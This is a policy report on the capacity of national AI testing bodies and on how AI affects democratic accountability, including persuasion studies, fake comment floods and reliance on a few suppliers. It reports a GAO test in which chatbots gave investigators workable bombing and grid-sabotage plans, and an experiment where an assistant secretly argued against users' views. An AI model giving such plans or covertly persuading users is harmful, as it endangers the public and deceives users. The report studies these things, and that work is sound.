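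Computing power can be a large expense when testing AI models. Suppose an institute gives a model ten attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, each attempt could cost up to $250 and the whole test up to $250,000. Testing eight models a year could then cost up to $2 million. A developer may let officials use its models for free, but this makes the officials more dependent on the developer.

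### The British, European and American bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute is probably the best equipped public testing body. DSIT, the science department that ran it until July 2026, reported that the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested over 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. The institute has reported funding of £66 million a year and has given outside researchers more than £15 million in grants.

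The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. Many of them promote AI research and adoption, so the number working on the risks of the most capable models is far smaller. The office's advantage is its legal power, since August 2026, to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines.

The US testing centre, part of NIST in the Commerce Department, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026.

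| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | US centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly budget | About £66 million | Part of the Commission's budget | $10 million to $11 million |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | More than 125 in all (2025) | About two dozen (estimate) |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Legal right | Voluntary agreements |
| Largest fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

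The estimate of US staff comes from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, in which the agency asks for another $16 million and 34 more posts for the centre. At the same ratio of money to posts, the centre's existing $11 million would pay for about 23 people.

### Checking the comparison with drug oversight

Kornbluh contrasts the centre's budget of about $10 million with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends overseeing drugs. Her figure for the centre is about right. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and Federal Budget IQ quotes the same limit from the statement that accompanied the spending law. NIST gives the centre's base for 2027 as $11 million.

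The FDA figure is out of date. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) lists about $2.1 billion for the human drugs programme for 2022 and $2.5 billion for 2026. The drugs programme therefore has about 250 times as much money as the AI centre, a larger gap than Kornbluh reported.

However, the two bodies do very different work. The FDA drugs programme has the equivalent of 6,929 full-time staff, who inspect factories, watch for side effects and decide whether companies may sell each new drug. The AI centre doesn't license anything. The size of the FDA programme is therefore a better guide to what it might cost to approve AI models the way the US approves drugs than to what a testing centre needs.

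Companies pay $1.8 billion of the FDA's drugs programme budget through fees, and taxpayers pay only the other $685 million. Similar fees could fund AI oversight without a yearly fight over taxpayers' money. Between 2021 and 2026, the FDA's total income from fees grew by about 32%, while its funding from Congress grew by about 4%. But an agency may become too eager to please the companies that fund it. US law partly guards against this by letting the FDA spend its fees only if Congress also contributes a minimum amount.

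Nobody seems to know how much the AI centre needs. NIST's request would raise the centre's budget to $27 million, though *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million. A bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because the right amount was not yet clear.

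With the extra money, NIST expects the centre to publish eight reports on tests of frontier models in 2027 instead of four. Budgets also take a long time to prepare. In Gates and Szakal's timetable, NIST submits its request for the year starting in October 2027 more than a year ahead. An agency that needs money for unexpected work must therefore have a reserve or take the money from other work.

### Technical advice for legislatures

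Legislators have to judge what agencies and companies tell them, but few have technical training. From 1974 to 1995, the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to help. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, chose its studies. Its staff consulted panels of outside experts and interested groups, then set out options without recommending one. In 1983 the office reported little evidence to support using lie detectors to screen employees. Five years later Congress banned most private employers from doing so.

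The office had published about 750 reports by the time a new Republican majority closed it to save money. Its last yearly budget was about $22 million, twice the AI centre's even without adjusting for inflation. Critics complained that its studies often took too long to be useful for votes in Congress. This weakness would be worse with AI, so a revived office would need to publish short updates as well as long studies. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

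The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has taken over some of this work. It set up a science and technology team in 2019. The president can't fire its head, who serves a 15-year term. GAO has a legal right to see agencies' records but not AI companies' records, though it can test the companies' products. In November 2026, according to Kornbluh, GAO reported on a test in which investigators pretended to be planning attacks. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all gave them workable plans for a bombing and for sabotaging the power grid, and each plan took less than 12 hours. We can't tell how much the chatbots added without knowing how far the investigators could have got with a search engine.

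Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, mainly writes short briefings that review existing research. In France, members of both houses run a similar office, while Germany's parliament hires a research institute for this work. These offices don't have the computing power or staff to test frontier models. They are useful because they work for parliament, so ministers can't tell them what to leave out.

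### The assessment of 24 countries

Qiao and colleagues' report for the World Internet Conference is the broadest recent attempt to compare countries' arrangements for AI oversight. The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, using laws, official announcements and other public information up to 31 August 2026. They gave each country one of five grades on each of 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions covering institutions, technical testing, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and international coordination. A country in the top two grades has "relatively stable arrangements".

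| Indicator | Share of countries with relatively stable arrangements |
| --- | --- |
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Safety research | Nearly half |
| Independent verification | More than 40% |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Attack-style testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |
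| Controlling how AI is deployed | About a fifth |

Governments appear to find it easier to write rules and standards than to build the teams that would check them. Qiao and colleagues suggest that testing is weak because it depends on specialist staff, accumulated tools and steady investment.

The percentages are rough. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a secretive government can look less prepared than it is. They chose countries partly because information about them was available, and 13 of the 24 are high-income, so the results don't describe the world as a whole. EU laws count separately for France, Germany and Italy, and a state's law can count for its whole country. General laws that don't mention AI don't count, even if prosecutors use them against AI fraud. The researchers sensibly did not combine the grades into a ranking.

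The main limitation for judging capacity is that many of the questions are about whether something exists, not whether it is large enough. Two examples are whether a country has a dedicated budget for AI governance and whether it has a national AI safety institute. The UK and the US could both get a "yes" on each, although the UK institute has about eight times as much money as the US one.

### Dependence on companies

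A British minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the AI Security Institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This access is an achievement, but it is voluntary, so a developer could give the institute less time next year, or none. Officials who need a developer's goodwill therefore have a reason to avoid embarrassing it. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

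Companies also know a lot that governments don't, such as how many people use a product, how often it fails and what their unreleased models can do. Cryptographers learned of the new attack on encryption standards because Anthropic chose to disclose it. A legal right to see company records reduces this gap, but officials still have to know which records to ask for. Evaluators who work inside the company, as Amodei proposes, would be more likely to find that out.

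Separating the testers from the officials who impose fines, as US aviation does with near misses, can help keep information flowing. This works best if the testers also have a legal right of access to fall back on. Xavier adds that a public body can't pass its own responsibility to a supplier, so a ministry that relies on a vendor's test results still has to answer for the system it uses.

### Losing staff to industry

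Most of the new American posts would pay $143,913 or $169,279 a year. The UK institute has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000. These salaries are high for government, but Kornbluh says Anthropic's share sale made hundreds of its employees worth more than $100 million each.

Turnover reduces an institute's capacity by more than the number of vacancies, because new staff are not fully productive at first. If engineers stay for two years, and each replacement takes six months to hire and three more to learn the job, a post is empty or only partly productive for 9 of every 30 months. An institute with 100 posts would then have about 70 fully productive engineers on average. The House bill would also limit how many "critical technical experts" the US centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too.

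Governments both gain and lose expertise when people move between government and industry. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led governance work at OpenAI. In the other direction, Paul Christiano, who led AI safety work at the US institute under Biden, now sits on OpenAI's board. Some officials may go easy on a company they hope to join. Governments can reduce this risk by requiring a waiting period before officials take such jobs, and by keeping new recruits away from tests of their former employer's models. But strict rules would make recruitment harder.

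### Duties without powers

Hansard also records the MP Anneliese Dodds complaining that the UK institute's testing before release "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images". The institute has no power to stop a release, so it could not have blocked Grok even if it had predicted the images. Earlier in the same exchange, a minister said that regulations already covered AI at the point of use, and that a 2026 law let the government bring more chatbots under rules on illegal content.

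Both were partly right. A testing institute doesn't need the power to ban products if a regulator with that power has to respond to its warnings. Without that requirement, the public may believe they are protected when the institute can only give advice.

A body's duties can also exceed its budget. Obernolte argued that his own bill gave the US centre too many responsibilities for $20 million a year. When a legislature adds a duty, it should estimate how many staff the work requires and either fund them or drop another task.

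### Political redirection

In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer focus on bias or free speech, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. An elected government is entitled to set such priorities, but another body then has to work on the harms the institute drops.

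The US administration has instead shifted its emphasis towards free speech. NIST's budget request includes $5 million for evaluating frontier models, with the aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Under the request, the centre would also help American companies dominate foreign competitors. Officials with that goal may hesitate to announce that an American model is dangerous. The US had a similar conflict with nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

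The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). His successor resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and the head of NIST has been acting director since. By August the centre had stopped publishing its research, and Congress was asking why. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre to report to it informally.

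Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes, while others hope that the centre will gain influence and money. The UK institute also moved closer to power in July, to a new office serving the prime minister and cabinet, according to The Stack. This may help its warnings reach people who can act. In November its directors published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The new office also houses a taskforce that promotes AI in public services, so the institute could face a conflict of aims. The American centre's silence about its tests is more worrying than its new reporting line, because it prevents outsiders from checking them.

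Kornbluh wants an expert agency with its own source of funding, like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of a yearly vote in Congress. This protects an agency's funding from Congress, but the agency's own leaders can still choose not to request it. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head, appointed by President Trump, requested no new money.

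### A checklist for judging a national body

A reader can use these questions to judge any country's arrangements. One bad answer can matter more than several good ones, since even excellent engineers can do little without access to the models. The UK institute does well on skills but poorly on legal access. The EU AI Office has strong legal powers but has yet to show that it has enough engineers to use them. The US centre does poorly on most of the questions.

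| Question | Good sign | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can its staff run difficult tests? | Experienced engineers and few empty posts | Long vacancies, or reliance on companies' own results |
| Does it have enough computing power? | It can pay for repeated tests with high token limits | It tests only as much as developers offer for free |
| Can it see models and records? | A legal right that covers models companies use only internally | Developers choose what it sees and when |
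| Is its money secure? | Funding for several years, with a reserve | A yearly limit and new duties without new money |
| Can it publish bad news? | A fixed timetable and a head whom ministers can't easily fire | Reports stop without explanation |
| Who acts on its warnings? | A named regulator has to respond by a deadline | Nobody has to respond |
| Does it have conflicting aims? | A separate body promotes the industry | The same officials promote AI and test it |
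| Who covers the harms it leaves out? | Another funded body | Nobody |
| Does the legislature have its own advisers? | A permanent technical office that works for all parties | Legislators rely on ministers and lobbyists |

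## Keeping fast decisions accountable to voters

An agency with enough staff, money and access can act quickly, but voters still need to know what it did and have a way to remove the people responsible. Fast decisions make this harder because they leave less time for public debate. AI can also damage the elections, consultations and public discussion that voters use to hold governments to account.

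### Why speed favours executives

The political theorist William Scheuerman has long argued that a faster society shifts power away from legislatures. *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (Scheuerman, 2002) distinguishes three kinds of acceleration: technology gets faster, jobs and companies change within one generation instead of over several, and people fit more into each day. Acceleration makes the pacing problem worse, especially for constitutions, which are meant to last indefinitely. Amending a constitution with wide public participation is slow, which favours quicker and less democratic ways of changing it.

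In a later book, *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, Scheuerman applies this to the separation of powers. Its designers expected the executive to act quickly, and legislatures and courts to deliberate. If more problems seem urgent, the executive will handle more of them.

The usual defence of executive power is that only one person at the top can respond fast enough. John Locke's example was an official who pulls down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. Scheuerman replies in Verfassungsblog's *President Trump's 'Get it Done Faster' Emergency* (2019) that modern executives are huge organisations and often slow themselves. He also describes how a leader can misuse the argument. In February 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency to pay for a border wall, and explained, "I just want to get it done faster, that's all." Congress had already acted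 by passing a budget, but he disliked its decision.

Legislatures can act quickly. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020. Legislatures take longer when their members disagree, which is often when the public most needs a debate. An essay in The Brooklyn Rail (2017) distinguishes the slowness of deliberation from the slowness of institutions that fail to deliberate. The EU's negotiations over the AI Act were slow partly because of deliberation, but the delay in the Act's technical standards had little to do with democracy.

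Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, objects that theories of acceleration are too general. Governments have struggled greatly with slow problems, such as global warming and ageing populations, and can sometimes regulate fast-moving ones. Politicians also influence the pace. For example, a mayor can promise urgent action in public while consulting carefully in private. In a research proposal, *SLOMODEMO proposal*, the political scientist Kees van Kersbergen similarly writes that acceleration theory lacks "causal and empirical precision". Scheuerman's argument therefore gives legislators a good reason to check who gains from a claim of urgency, but does not show that fast technology must weaken parliaments.

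### The case for delegating to agencies

Legislatures can keep up without handing everything to a president by delegating technical decisions, such as updating a threshold, to agencies. A US agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, answer the significant ones and defend the result in court. A president can issue an order overnight without any of these steps, so delegating to agencies can be more accountable.

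Critics reply that voters can't dismiss an agency's experts, and that much of the expertise on AI belongs to the companies the agency is supposed to regulate. Some questions are also not technical. Specialists can estimate how many patients a diagnostic program would misdiagnose, but they can't determine from their training how many mistakes are acceptable in exchange for cheaper care.

Legislators could make that choice themselves and leave the measurement to the agency. For example, they could bar hospitals from using software that misses more than 5% of sepsis cases, and let the agency decide how to test the software. Legislators often avoid setting such limits because opponents can blame them for every death that results from a miss the limit allows.

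### Safeguards and their costs

Publishing test results lets voters judge whether officials had good reasons for a decision. If some details are too dangerous to publish, officials could share them privately with a legislative committee, as intelligence agencies do. But committee members may then learn of a serious failure and be unable to tell voters about it. Setting a fixed date for releasing the details would limit how long they stay secret.

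Emergency powers need a time limit, and the law must specify who has to act when it runs out. The SAFE AI Act would let the US government stop a dangerous model in an emergency. Under an existing law on national emergencies, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto this, so the support of 34 of the 100 senators is enough to keep it going. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end Trump's border emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions. If the law instead required both houses to vote to continue an emergency, the president would need a majority in each.

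Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired after two years, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them. However, ministers imposed lockdowns under a 1984 law instead, and MPs did not debate the first lockdown rules until more than five weeks after they took effect. Legislative review therefore has to cover every power that ministers might use. Time limits also create a safety risk, because a company that knows a shutdown order will lapse after 30 days may wait it out, even if its model is still dangerous.

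Courts can protect people whom the majority ignores. In February 2020 a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. The court found that the system was too secret for anyone to check. But this protection came more than five years after the 2014 law that authorized the system.

Judges can act faster through emergency orders, but they then decide with less information. *Who Controls Constitutional Time*, an essay on the US Supreme Court, notes that such orders usually come without full briefing but often determine what happens in practice. It also describes a feedback loop in which quick rulings encourage the government to bring more urgent requests. For an order to shut down an AI model, a sensible compromise would be to keep the order in force while a judge hears the full case, with a fixed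 deadline for the hearing. If the government turned out to be wrong, the law could provide compensation for the company's losses.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen partly by lot to learn about a question, discuss it and give advice. Taiwan held one on AI-generated scams in March 2024, when scammers were using advertisements with fake videos of celebrities to cheat people out of their savings. The digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers. It chose 447 volunteers who, as a group, roughly matched the population. They met online for one day, in groups of about ten, and supported making platforms verify who pays for advertisements. In July, parliament passed a law requiring this.

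Four months from a public meeting to a law is very fast. We can't tell how much the assembly changed the law, because the government already wanted to act against scams. The participants also volunteered, so they were probably more interested in the subject than their neighbours. Matching a sample by age and region doesn't correct for this.

During its presidency of the EU Council in 2024, Belgium invited 60 people, chosen by lot, to spend three weekends between February and April discussing AI's future in Europe. EU legislators had already agreed on the main text of the AI Act, so the panel's advice, which was not binding, came too late to affect that deal.

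A citizens' assembly has more influence if politicians have to respond to it. In Belgium's small German-speaking region, the parliament has to debate its assemblies' recommendations and explain any that it rejects. A government could keep a standing panel on AI with a similar guarantee. With a panel already in place, it would not have to spend months recruiting people for each new question. The members would need replacing regularly, because people who spend years with officials and lobbyists become less like ordinary voters.

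### How AI can weaken democratic institutions

These safeguards depend on governments still being able to find out what people want. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (2026), by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues at the University of Toronto, ETH Zürich and elsewhere, examines how AI could prevent this. It divides government into three stages: citizens send in votes, comments and complaints; institutions turn these into decisions; and the public learns of the decisions and can contest them.

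AI can interfere at every stage. It may make people's opinions more alike or reinforce the opinions they already have, fill public debate with material that nobody has time to check, and overwhelm officials with messages. Governments may also make decisions with systems that nobody can audit, or come to depend on a few suppliers. None of this requires AI to replace most human work, as gradual disempowerment does. It doesn't require badly behaved models either, since a million polite, lawful letters can still stop an office from functioning.

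The paper gives more evidence for some of these routes than for others. Researchers have tested persuasion the most thoroughly. The paper also predicts both that AI will make opinions more alike and that it will push them apart, and says it is hard to know which effect will be stronger.

### What persuasion experiments found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total. The researchers came mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. Some were elite debaters, including four world champions, who also helped choose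 the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

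The changes are relative to a chat about a neutral subject. During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

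In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from professional canvassers. But AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The effect on new donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

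These participants had agreed to spend a median of 14 minutes in a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and let people get used to it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups for the next eight weeks:

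- One group's assistant secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- Another group used a normal assistant.
- The third group also used a normal assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The secret arguments changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation changed it by 21 points (interval 16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the secret arguments had a small but statistically significant effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

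The assistant rarely had a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Rarity doesn't fully explain the smaller effect, because even after adjusting for who received the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimated it at only about a fifth of the open conversation's. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a long discussion full of facts.

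Comparing 1 point with 21 somewhat exaggerates the lasting difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 14% of AI's initial effect remained after ten months. If the 21 points faded by the same proportion, about 3 would remain.

Even the restrained assistant hurt its owner commercially, because its users were more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people, but would also be easier to catch. Independent auditors could look for political bias by regularly asking chatbots the same political questions and comparing the answers.

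### Were the fears about elections overstated?

The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that experts had warned the 2024 US presidential election would be the "first AI election", with a flood of deepfakes. Felix Simon, a researcher on AI and news, argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that a future in which AI persuasion skews election results "isn't even close". The main reason to doubt the warnings is that to persuade voters, campaigns have to get their attention as well as produce a message, and many voters avoid politics or already have firm loyalties.

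The congressional elections of November 2026 were a tougher test. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Groups affiliated with the Republicans produced 90% of the advertisements, and the party lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). These results make a huge effect unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one, because nobody knows how the candidates would have done without the advertisements.

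*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Chatbot answers about when, where and how to vote were generally accurate 92% to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish. Even at those rates, if each of those about 21 million adults asked one such question, between 1 million and 1.7 million would get a wrong answer.

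AI still does not appear to decide elections, but this is less certain than before. A 1-point effect could matter in a very close race. If a third of voters used a biased chatbot and one in 100 of them switched to the other candidate, the winning margin would change by about two-thirds of a point. Joe Biden won Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin by less than that in 2020. Opinions about candidates should be harder to change than opinions about basic income, so the true effect would probably be smaller.

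Campaigns could also start the conversations themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that US campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and some now reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters. Contacting voters first would avoid the main obstacle in the eight-week experiment, if voters replied.

AI can harm an election without changing anyone's vote. Simon is more concerned about a steady loss of trust in institutions. In the Brennan Center's tests, chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Someone who asks a chatbot whether a picture of ballots in a dumpster is real may therefore get the wrong answer.

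### Floods of comments and ballot initiatives

Between elections, people can influence rules by commenting on them. This process was vulnerable to fake comments even before generative AI. In 2017 the US telecoms regulator received about 22 million comments on its plan to end net neutrality, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies submitted 8.5 million of them, and one college student submitted another 7.7 million. Many were easy to spot because they repeated the same few texts, but AI can word every comment differently.

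At $5 per million tokens, an AI model could write a million comments of 500 tokens each for $2,500. Ten officials who each read 20 comments an hour for seven hours a day would need 714 working days, or nearly three years, to read them all.

A filter can catch nearly all AI comments and still leave officials with more of them than genuine ones. If an agency receives one million AI comments and 10,000 genuine ones, a filter that removes 99% of the AI comments and 5% of the genuine ones leaves 10,000 AI comments and 9,500 genuine ones. The agency also loses 500 genuine comments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that agencies will respond with complicated forms or paid priority, which would favour people with money and lawyers. They recommend ways for people to prove that they are human without giving up their privacy.

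A flood of AI-generated comments does less damage if officials treat a consultation as a search for good arguments, because they can then count a million versions of the same argument as one. Comment totals from an open website were never a good measure of public opinion, and a random survey is much better.

Ballot initiatives are harder to protect because their outcome depends on how many people support them. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), by the political scientist David Altman, considers countries where citizens can put a proposed law to a public vote. Altman has found that such votes can act as "safety valves" when politicians ignore a problem. AI makes every step easier, since it can draft the law, organise signature collection and write a different appeal for each voter. In his fictional scenario, set in 2029, an AI system with secret funders turns anxiety about immigration into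 a proposal for mass deportation. It does in days what once took activists years, and the proposal passes with 58% of the vote.

Cheaper campaigns are not necessarily bad for democracy, because they could also help small groups without rich backers. The scenario depends on AI being very persuasive at scale. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the evidence on whether AI becomes more persuasive when it tailors messages to each person as conflicting. David Altman includes the 2016 Brexit vote among his early warnings, but the vote took place years before today's generative AI.

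His remedies include marking AI-generated content, having algorithms independently audited, and running AI platforms in the public interest. A simpler safeguard is to guarantee time for debate after the signatures have been collected. In Switzerland, the government and parliament examine each initiative and can offer voters a counter-proposal, a process that often takes years. AI can speed up the collection of signatures there without bringing the vote much closer, though good proposals are delayed too.

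### Dependence on a few suppliers

Most governments can't build a frontier model, so they rent one, an arrangement that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call "rentership". A government can lose access if another country restricts chips, a cloud company cuts off its service, or a developer withdraws the model. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the US imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. Losing a foreign AI model that processes benefits or drafts rulings would disrupt an office much more than losing email.

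The developer also decides what its model will refuse to do and how it discusses sensitive subjects. If several ministries use the same model for policy advice, those choices could influence all of them without anyone having voted on them. A ministry with its own experts can notice this influence and reject the model's advice, but one that has replaced its experts with AI may not be able to.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that public bodies run several models side by side, compare their answers to the same questions, and make sure they can change supplier without rebuilding their systems. A government could also keep an open-weight model on its own computers, which no supplier can switch off. This would take money and staff time, and the model would usually be some months behind the most advanced models, but these are minor drawbacks for tasks like sorting letters or summarising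 reports.

### AI that helps officials and citizens keep up

The same technology can help governments hear from more people in less time. In 2025 the UK government tested an AI tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. It identified nearly the same themes as officials who had read the responses. Officials can check such a tool by reading a random sample of responses. If they read 400, they have a 98% chance of seeing an argument that appears in 1% of all responses. They would probably miss a point that only one person raised, so the tool also needs to pick out unusual responses for officials to read.

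Election offices could use AI to write voting information for their own areas, but Bode and Groome report that many lack access to the tools, or the time and skills to use them well. Poor communication between AI companies and election officials makes this worse. That communication could be improved cheaply before the 2028 presidential election, for example by giving each state's officials a named contact at every major AI company.

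AI may also speed up deliberation. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments in which small groups of British people wrote their views on divisive questions, and an AI model drafted a statement that the whole group might accept. The participants criticised the draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. A citizens' assembly could use such a tool to find common ground in hours instead of days. Its members would still need time to question experts, because a group can quickly agree on a statement that is wrong.
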